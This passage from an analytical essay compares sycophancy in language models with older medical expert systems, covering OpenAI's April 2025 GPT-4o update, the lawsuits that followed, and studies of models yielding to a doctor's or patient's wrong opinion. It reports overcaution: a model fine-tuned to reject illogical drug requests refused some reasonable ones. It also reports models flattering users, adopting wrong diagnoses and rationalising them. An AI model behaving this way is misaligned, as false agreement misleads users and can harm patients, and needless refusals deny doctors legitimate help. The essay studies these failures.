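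The improvement also depends on what Anthropic measured. In tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Sonnet 5 usually adopted the user's wrong suggestion. Both findings can be true, because a model may praise less and hold its position better in conversation and still accept an answer the user put in the question.

Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real conversations where users asked Claude for personal advice, and Willison (2026) quotes the results from its article *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

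The higher rates appeared on subjects where facts are hard to check and a gentle reply may be appropriate. A classifier can't easily distinguish flattering a user about a spiritual experience from respecting a belief that nobody can test. Conversations about relationships usually include only one side of the story. The classifier also judged manner and content together, so the figures don't show whether Claude mainly praised too much or changed its advice to please people.

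### How much a personality explains

When designers write every line, as they did for ELIZA and for Siri's reply to insults, the personality they wrote explains almost all of the program's manner. In a language model, the written text is only one influence, because the model also learns a soothing tone from SFT examples and raters' judgments. Still, developers can change that tone within weeks by rewriting a prompt, and they ask for empathy in their published guidelines, so they have chosen much of the model's manner even where they did not write its words.

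A written personality explains much less of the content. Even before they were trained to be warmer, the models in the warmth study made more errors when users stated false beliefs. Yao and colleagues found that base models, which had no assistant personality, also deferred to claims. Asking for warmth did not create these tendencies, though it can strengthen them considerably, as the results for Qwen-32b showed.

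OpenAI and Anthropic ask for kindness and forbid this agreement in the same documents. If one of their assistants warmly assures a doctor that drug B is a good choice, its warmth follows the company's instructions but its recommendation violates them.

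## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the question of responsibility

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them far more than before, although the company's Model Spec already contained a rule against sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. It said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update therefore changed the content of the model's answers as well as their tone.

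### How OpenAI made and released the update

In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec, and liked by users. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

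The update also changed, among other things, the model's memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that look harmless on their own can add up. Suppose a developer's combined reward gives answers that correct the user 0.25 more than answers that agree with a mistake, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.1 towards agreement. Tested alone, each change leaves correction ahead by 0.15. With all three combined, agreement leads by 0.05, and training that had been reducing agreement starts to amplify it, as the theorem of Shapira and colleagues predicts. OpenAI gave no such figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

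OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. The automated tests generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release thought its behaviour was "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

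*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes the same decision. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language.

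The two accounts differ on what the testers reported. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be accurate if the team discussed it informally and nobody entered it in the formal review. The difference matters for responsibility because overruling staff who have correctly identified a problem is a worse mistake than overruling staff who are vaguely uneasy.

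OpenAI finished releasing HH, the GPT-4o update, on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

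### The system prompt before and after

OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, so outsiders had to extract them from ChatGPT. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares copies from before and after the Sunday change. The earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to be warm yet honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

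At first, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin seemed to blame the old wording. He announced that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt since well before the behaviour changed. If so, it can't explain the change by itself, although it may have made the effect of the new training worse.

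The line is still an example of deference that somebody designed, though the deference was in manner, since a model can copy a user's casual tone and still disagree. OpenAI wrote that the new prompt quickly removed much of the harm, but it published no measurements, so it is unclear whether the model became more willing to disagree or only stopped gushing.

### The reward and the metrics

Users' approval influenced the update at two points. The thumbs ratings helped determine which answers the model learned to produce during training, and the A/B tests later helped determine which finished version OpenAI released to the public. People often conflate these two uses when they accuse OpenAI of training ChatGPT to keep users hooked. OpenAI did use return visits to judge finished versions, but it didn't list them among the training rewards in either account.

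If OpenAI had left the thumbs ratings out of training, the most flattering version could still have won the A/B tests. Ignoring the A/B tests would not have stopped training on the thumbs ratings from teaching HH to agree. Choosing the most popular of several versions also applies optimisation pressure, though far less than training on a large number of scored answers.

The two uses of approval also differ in how much people had to decide. The thumbs ratings changed the model automatically, but the A/B results went to people who could have distrusted them. OpenAI accepted this when it wrote that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

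Willison wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, that he was surprised OpenAI seemed to be training on the thumbs ratings in this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers.

The table sorts the main steps by the origin of the deference.

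| Step | What OpenAI chose | Origin of the deference |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a supportive default personality | Supportiveness | By-product of a chosen trait |
| Telling the model to match the user's tone | Mirroring | Chosen, but only in manner |
| Training on thumbs ratings | Rewarding answers that users liked | Learned, though nobody specified it |
| Releasing HH | Trusting users' reactions over testers' doubts | Learned, then released despite warnings |
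| Going back to the March version | Keeping its gains in science, mathematics and coding | Discovered and kept |

In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful and supportive, and acknowledged that such qualities can have unintended side effects. The release of HH is the hardest step to classify as a design choice or a by-product of training, because OpenAI had been warned but had not measured the behaviour, and so did not know how sycophantic the model was.

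### What OpenAI did once it knew

OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. The company described its behaviour as "more balanced", and it was more balanced than HH. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It knowingly returned hundreds of millions of people to a model that its chief executive considered too sycophantic, and GPT-4o remained the default until August.

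OpenAI also changed its rules for launches. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to run an opt-in trial with users before some releases and to announce even minor updates. It could now block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, based on testers' impressions, even if the A/B tests looked good. Under this rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped HH. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on users' ratings. The change in weighting should reduce the reward for flattery that users soon tire of, but not for flattery they keep enjoying.

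GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality. The same month, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

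A friendlier personality carried the risk that Ibrahim and colleagues had found in their warmth experiments, though it would not necessarily be sycophantic. The complaints also pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction from those in April, when users objected to too much flattery.

GPT-4o still had admirers when OpenAI began to retire it. An item on Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* calls the model a "fan-favorite" and reports that OpenAI told outside developers they would lose access to its ChatGPT version on 16 February 2026. A spokesperson stressed that the deadline did not apply to ChatGPT itself.

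### Do people prefer a sycophantic assistant?

OpenAI's A/B tests suggest that people return to a model that flatters them, but HH also differed in other ways from the models it was compared with. An experiment can isolate the effect of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues described two experiments in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The final version, published in *Science* in March 2026, adds a third and brings the number of participants to 2,405.

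The first two experiments used imagined disputes, and the reply either took the participant's side or agreed with a Reddit forum that had blamed the writer. The third used live eight-round conversations about a real conflict. The table shows the differences, in points on seven-point scales, between people who received sycophantic replies and those who did not.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of the reply | Would use the adviser again |
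|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. The harm to their judgment was larger than the gain in their ratings. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

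The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies independently of the side they took, so that some were warm and informal and others were neutral. Tone made no significant difference to how right participants thought they themselves were or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply. These participants trusted it more, but replies that took participants' side influenced their judgment to a similar degree whether they were labeled as written by a person or by an AI.

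These results are weaker evidence about ordinary assistants than they first appear, because the experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, according to the preprint, the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may prefer an adviser who approves of them to one who condemns them, yet like an adviser who tactfully points out a mistake just as much as the approving one. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants often read neutrality as approval. But their experiments can't show how many users a company would lose by making its assistant honest and kind.

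Participants also said after a single conversation that they intended to return, but nobody checked whether they did. OpenAI's tests recorded real visits, but they compared versions that differed in many respects besides sycophancy. Together, the study and the tests make it likely that sycophancy increases use, at least for a time.

The public reaction to HH seems to contradict this, since many users hated it. One explanation is that A/B tests measure the average user's response, while complaints come from the most vocal users. Another is that people enjoy agreement only while they believe it is honest. Participants in the experiments often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest". Praise for a soggy cereal café is harder to mistake for an honest opinion. If the second explanation is right, users' complaints will lead developers to remove the most blatant sycophancy and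 leave the kind that people don't notice.

### Does optimising for approval amount to designing sycophancy?

A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards something that serves the company at their expense, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Some critics call sycophancy a dark pattern, arguing that a company that optimises for approval has in effect designed the resulting flattery, even if nobody asked for it. Their argument assumes that the company chose approval as a target, could foresee the result, gained from it and kept it.

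OpenAI chose approval as a target when it added the thumbs ratings to the reward. It had also made return visits an important measure of success. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when the company first hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it would matter. OpenAI replies that approval was only one of many signals, and that it included others partly to keep answers correct and in line with the Model Spec. This is a good answer to the charge that it optimised for approval alone, but OpenAI is still responsible for the balance between the signals, because nobody else could set it.

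There is also a strong case that OpenAI could have foreseen the result. A researcher named the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues published their study of raters' preferences in 2023. OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at the company, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

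OpenAI replied that it had expected a fairly subtle update and that no set of tests can catch every problem. It added that far fewer people had used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. These points explain why the company may have misjudged how serious the consequences would be, but not why it had no test for a fault that its own rules named. Foreseeing a side effect is different from designing it, but a drug company that expects its medicine to cause nausea still has to measure the nausea, warn patients and decide whether the benefit is worth it.

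Whether OpenAI gained is harder to establish. HH was in use for a few days, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the episode an embarrassing stumble. The milder versions that stayed in service are more likely to have benefited the company, because updates early in 2025 increased the use of ChatGPT. However, those updates also improved the model's abilities, and no published figure separates the effect of better answers from that of flattery.

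OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that returning users show the product is useful. This is often true, but a study the company ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives reason for caution. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. Either way, a high return rate alone can't show that users are benefiting.

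The last premise has to be judged separately for HH and GG. OpenAI withdrew HH within days of releasing it, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to profit from flattery. It kept GG for months after Altman had criticised it because, it said, GG was better at other things, and this may well have been true. A developer can accept a fault for the sake of an improvement without wanting the fault. But once OpenAI knew about GG's sycophancy and kept offering the model, the sycophancy was part of a product it had decided to sell.

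The argument therefore succeeds in part. It shows that OpenAI was responsible for the sycophancy, because the company set up the reward, neglected an obvious test and overruled the people who noticed something wrong. It doesn't show that OpenAI designed HH to be sycophantic in the way that MYCIN's builders, who knew what their rule would do and set its limits in advance, designed their program to favour a drug the doctor had already started. The claim of deliberate design is closer to the truth for GG, although OpenAI had decided to keep that version's sycophancy rather than to create it.

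### How the lawsuits describe the design

Plaintiffs have made stronger claims in court. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. According to PolitiFact, seven other parties sued that November, with claims that included wrongful death and negligence. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This fault differs from a reward that favours agreement, though both could affect the same conversation.

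Florida was the first state to sue. In a complaint filed on 1 June 2026, the Florida Attorney General (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" and alleges that OpenAI built it to draw users into ever deeper conversations "regardless of truth or safety". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI profited from it through subscriptions and training data. OpenAI describes the sycophancy as an unintended result of combining several changes.

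One of the ten counts in Florida's complaint is for design defect under strict liability, which can make a company liable for a dangerous product without proof that the company was careless. Florida alleges that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its risks outweighed its benefits, and that OpenAI could have reduced the harm with a reasonable alternative design. As alternatives, it suggests leaving out the harmful features and following the advice of OpenAI's own scientists on safety testing.

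The design-defect count doesn't mention sycophancy by name. The dangers it lists are unprompted suggestions about self-harm and violence, behavioural addiction in teenagers and cognitive decline. Sycophancy appears in the earlier allegations on which the count relies. Florida would therefore have to show both that the chatbot agreed with users and that this helped to cause those harms.

Some of the evidence in the complaint is weak on this point. Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT answered "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Without knowing what people asked, nobody can tell how many of those answers should have been "no". The case of Allan Brooks is more telling. ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed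 with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Brooks had repeatedly asked whether the theory was real, so a truthful answer would have disappointed him. However, this is a single, atypical case.

The legal question about design differs from the one in this comparison of assistants and consultation systems. Florida alleges that the defect lies in the product OpenAI released. Under this count, the state would not need to prove that anyone had specified the behaviour, and behaviour the model learned from thumbs ratings could qualify as a defect. Intention plays a limited part even in the unfair trade practices claims. Florida's law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and counts a violation as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

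Florida's negligence count is closer to what OpenAI has admitted. The state alleges that the company failed to test ChatGPT's safety adequately, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it launched the April update with no test for sycophancy. That admission covers one update and one kind of test, and it doesn't establish that the missing test caused any particular injury.

On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. The subpoena covers model sycophancy and the company's strategies for engaging and retaining users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. OpenAI's internal messages could show whether anyone there wanted a more agreeable model because it would keep people coming back, which the company's public accounts can't establish. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously, according to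 Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, each in its own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rely on consumer protection laws. Announcing Arizona's suit, the state's attorney general accused OpenAI of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety. A deception claim depends on what OpenAI told its customers, so a state might win without proving how the model became sycophantic.

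OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. The reply concerns safeguards added around the model, such as parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and does not address the states' claim that OpenAI made the model agreeable on purpose.

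## The same test for both kinds of system: the doctor is wrong

The practical importance of an assistant's agreeableness, whoever is responsible for it, depends on what happens to the advice when the user is wrong. No experiment has tested the consultation programs of the 1980s and language models with the same protocol. The evidence on the older programs has to come from their rules and published designs, while the evidence on language models comes from tests in which researchers planted a wrong opinion.

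### The drug case in three systems

The doctor favours drug B, but the laboratory report shows that the bacterium resists B and that drug A would work. A MYCIN-style program uses the laboratory results but not the doctor's preference, so it recommends A whichever drug the doctor favours. It still recommends A if the doctor then enters B as an alternative. The doctor could change the recommendation only by misreporting the patient's data, for example by leaving out the resistance result.

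A critiquing program like ONCOCIN receives the same facts and forms its own plan before the doctor enters B, so it still chooses A and lists the difference. Because its designers chose to have it ignore small differences, it might not report a slightly high dose, but it would report a drug that the bacterium resists.

A language model reads the doctor's opinion along with the report. It may recommend A, switch to B, or mention the resistance but still present the choice as close. If it recommends A and the doctor objects, its next answer can change the advice.

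The table shows how each system defers in this case and where the deference came from.

| Form of deference | MYCIN-style program | Critiquing program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The doctor can prescribe B anyway. Designed. | The doctor can keep B without justifying it. Designed. | The doctor decides, unless the developer connects the model to something that acts on its own. Designed. |
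| Manner | Plain text, with comparisons phrased to avoid irritation. Designed. | Comments on the doctor's own plan in place of an opening verdict. Designed. | Often warm or flattering. Partly requested by developers, partly learned. |
| Content | A bare preference has no effect. A drug already started gets some favour, within limits. Designed. | The standard is fixed, but small differences go unmentioned. Designed. | The recommendation may move towards B. Mostly learned, and sometimes a by-product of training for warmth. |

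### When a specialist is wrong

Several medical experiments are similar to the drug case because they give a model a specialist's mistaken opinion. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, prepared 200 cases, half of them with an image. They gave each case to ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 in three versions. One had no hint, one added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a particular wrong diagnosis, and one attributed the same wrong diagnosis to an oral and maxillofacial radiologist.

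The models were right in 58.8% of cases with no hint, but in only 35.5% when the prompt included the radiologist's wrong diagnosis. The odds that a model would adopt the wrong diagnosis were 2.92 times as high when it was attributed to the radiologist as when it was unattributed. Gemini was the most accurate without a hint, at 65%, but its accuracy fell by half with the radiologist's diagnosis in the prompt, and it adopted the mistake in 54% of cases. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by only 15.5 percentage points.

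The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the radiologist's mistake, their average rating fell only from about 90 to 77. Right answers no longer had noticeably higher ratings than wrong ones, so a doctor could not have used the ratings to spot the bad advice.

Geduk and colleagues ran each version once, with the models' extended reasoning switched off. The models were right less than 60% of the time to begin with, so they should often listen to a radiologist. Because the radiologist in this experiment was always wrong, the results show how much damage a mistaken specialist can do, but they don't show that listening to specialists is a bad policy.

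Models did better on medical exam questions, where they were usually right on their own. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, added "I think the correct answer is x" to each question, naming a wrong option, and in another version put "I am a Medical Expert" in front of it. They scored each model by how often it switched from a right answer to the suggested one, minus an estimate of how often it would have done so by switching at random. DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 0.04 with the plain suggestion to 0.27 with the expert's, and Mistral Large 3's rose from 0.10 to 0.31. GPT-4o's rose only from 0.03 to 0.06. Models that reason at length before answering were not safer, because they often used their reasoning to justify the expert's answer.

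Doctors can also build a mistake into a request without stating any opinion. For example, a doctor might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, wrote 50 requests that treated two names for the same drug as two different drugs. The models could match the names when asked, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% and gave the right reason.

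Developers have since replaced these models, but the newer ones Botas and colleagues tested also deferred more when a task relied on a doubtful claim. In the drug case, telling the assistant to "write the order for drug B" may therefore be riskier than saying "I favour drug B".

### Whose mistake it is

Models give in more often to a mistaken physician than to a mistaken layperson. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 medical questions. They varied who the user claimed to be, what evidence they cited, when the false claim appeared and whether the system prompt contained the verified answer. When the user objected to a correct answer, the odds that the model gave in were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson. They were 2.19 times as high for a medical student but only 1.23 times as high for a nurse, so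 the models were not simply deferring to professional rank.

In the part of this experiment most like the drug case, the prompt included the verified answer and the user then disputed it. The models gave in 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% without the verified answer. A MYCIN-style program with the same facts would not have given in at all.

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on exam questions followed by one line endorsing an answer, changing only who gave the endorsement. On medical questions, this was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set correctly without an endorsement. Accuracy rose 38.1 percentage points when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell 35.6 when a physician endorsed a wrong one. A first-year student's wrong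 endorsement lowered it by only 1.9 points. The model also became more confident when a physician endorsed a wrong answer.

The same thing happens outside medicine. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of experts, friends or other language models had all chosen the same answer. On reading questions, the models followed nine mistaken experts 36.5% of the time and nine mistaken language models 16.0% of the time. Friends had about as much influence as language models. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the models rarely changed their original answer, but 91% of their changes on reading questions were towards the expert.

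Training on approval may not be the main source of this ranking, because Yao and colleagues found that base models already gave a professor more weight than an unreliable stranger. The ranking also varies between tests. Geduk and colleagues cite an experiment with five leading models in which vulnerable users, such as a medical student, drew more agreement than authority figures did.

### Hiding or delaying the doctor's opinion

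The order of steps in ONCOCIN's critiquing version protected its judgment, and some researchers have tried to give language models a similar order. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) customised GPT-4 to work with doctors on difficult diagnoses. In one arm of their trial, doctors wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the system with the case. The system prompt instructed the model to complete an independent analysis before considering the doctor's input, then to compare the two and criticise both.

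The model did not stay independent. The researchers noticed this in the transcripts and compared 58 cases from the two arms. When the model had received the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had received only the case, its list included all three of a comparable doctor's diagnoses in 3%. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The analysis was small and unplanned, and because the model listed five diagnoses, it could include the doctor's three and still rank a different diagnosis first.

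The instruction described an order of steps like ONCOCIN's but did not enforce it. The doctor's answers were in the customised GPT-4's input from the start, and telling it to ignore them at first did not remove them.

Developers can require the doctor to wait for the model's answer before giving an opinion. This protects the first answer but not later ones. Ping and colleagues found that models gave in to 2.53% of false claims that came with the question and 6.99% of those that came after a correct answer. They note that SycEval found the opposite on questions from the same collection, so the size and even the direction of this difference may depend on how researchers count.

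Invented sources made a claim more persuasive when it came with the question, but less persuasive when it came later as an objection. Models spent more of their reasoning checking the sources when they came with an objection. An objection without sources gave models nothing to check and worked best, with models giving in 8.69% of the time.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the same order with patients in place of doctors. Nine models each read a case and ranked five possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding new facts. Across 1,391 cases, the models ranked the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations. They changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7%, often to one nobody had suggested.

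Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT, did better than most. When the patient proposed a plausible alternative, they adopted it in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, but they changed their leading diagnosis, either to the patient's choice or to another, in 29.5% and 41.5%. Most of the cases were very hard, so many of the diagnoses that models dropped were probably already wrong. The loss of accuracy on the easier exam cases is therefore more informative. It was about 12 percentage points for both models. When patients voiced mild doubt without naming a diagnosis, the nine models changed their leading diagnosis in an average of 65% of conversations.

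ONCOCIN compared the doctor's plan with its own stored plan, but a language model's first answer is only more text in the conversation, and nothing makes the next answer match it. A developer could imitate ONCOCIN more closely by giving the model only the facts, saving its answer outside the conversation, and displaying that answer unchanged beside the doctor's plan. None of these experiments tested that arrangement. In the other arm of the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model did receive only the case, but doctors saw its opinion before giving theirs. They scored 8.9% better on final diagnoses and next steps than doctors who gave their own opinions first, but seeing the model's opinion first may also have made them less independent.

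Sycophancy also fell when Christophe and colleagues identified the user as a medical expert in the system prompt and left only "I think the answer is x" in the user's message. This removed most of the expert's extra influence. A hospital that describes its users in the system prompt may therefore see less sycophancy than the main results suggest, unless a doctor writes "as a cardiologist" in the conversation.

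### When the doctor is right

A program that ignores opinions will also ignore good ones. Suppose the doctor favours drug B because the patient once reacted badly to drug A. A MYCIN-style program can use this only if it asks about the reaction and has a rule that mentions it. Otherwise its advice will be wrong, though the doctor can still overrule it. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher at Stanford, built an addition called BAOBAB that would have let doctors volunteer information at the start of a consultation, but it never worked well enough to become part of MYCIN. A language model can take the reaction into account whenever the doctor mentions it, and change its recommendation for a good reason.

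Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, set a standard for how far an opinion with no reason attached should move an answer. Suppose a question has four options, and a source picks the right one with probability *r* and otherwise picks evenly among the other three. The source's choice should then multiply the odds of the option it names by:

3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

The table applies the test to a doctor who names drug B, one of four options. In the first case, the model has little evidence and gives B a 5% chance of being right. In the second, it has a laboratory report showing resistance and gives B a 0.1% chance.

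| How often the doctor is right | Odds of B multiplied by | Chance of B, starting from 5% | Chance of B, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 27 | 59% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 297 | 94% | 23% |

Without the laboratory report, a model should switch to B on the word of a doctor who is right 90% of the time. With the report, it should keep recommending A even if the doctor is right 99% of the time. The calculation assumes that the doctor's opinion rests on something besides the facts the model already has. If the doctor has only read the same report, the opinion deserves much less weight.

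Guo and colleagues used this standard to test two small models, from the Qwen and Gemma families. A source described as right 25% of the time should have had no effect, and one described as always wrong should have pushed the models away from the option it named. Instead, both sources pulled the models substantially towards the option they named. The models could use negative evidence when it was spelled out, because a plain statement that the answer was not X pushed them away from X. Larger models may do better, but these two did not weigh sources by their reliability.

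Other designs make the opinion worthless as evidence. Bajaj and Tiganj made each group right exactly as often as chance, so following the experts could not improve overall accuracy. But the models had no information about this, and nine agreeing experts are normally worth listening to. Manoranjan and colleagues avoided that objection by having some patients insist that they had a disease the researchers had invented. Gemma-3-27B adopted the invented diagnosis in half of these conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. Ibrahim and colleagues subtracted the errors that models made when the user stated no belief, to avoid counting ignorance as sycophancy.

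The results from Mammen and colleagues for right and wrong endorsements can be used to estimate how deference affects accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right in 90 of 100 cases and consults a model that responds to a physician as the small DeepSeek-R1 did on average. The model would agree with about 83 of the doctor's 90 right answers and correct about 2 of the 10 mistakes. Deferring would improve the model's score, since it would be right about 85 times, compared with 54 without the doctor's answer. But the doctor would be right 90 times without the model, which would miss about eight of the ten mistakes.

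Hiding the doctor's opinion from this model would not make it a good adviser. It would catch about 5 of the 10 mistakes but also contradict about 41 of the 90 right answers. The order of steps that protected ONCOCIN is useful only when the adviser is accurate enough that its disagreement suggests the doctor is wrong, as MYCIN was for meningitis.

Training a model to reject bad requests can also make it refuse reasonable ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of rejecting illogical drug requests. It then rejected all 100 new illogical requests about cancer drugs, up from 12 before the training. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a similarly trained Llama model complied with 12. Chen and colleagues call this a successful balance because the models explained their refusals and kept their scores on general tests. Twenty requests are too few for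 a precise rate, but doctors would probably stop using a program that refused a quarter of their reasonable requests.
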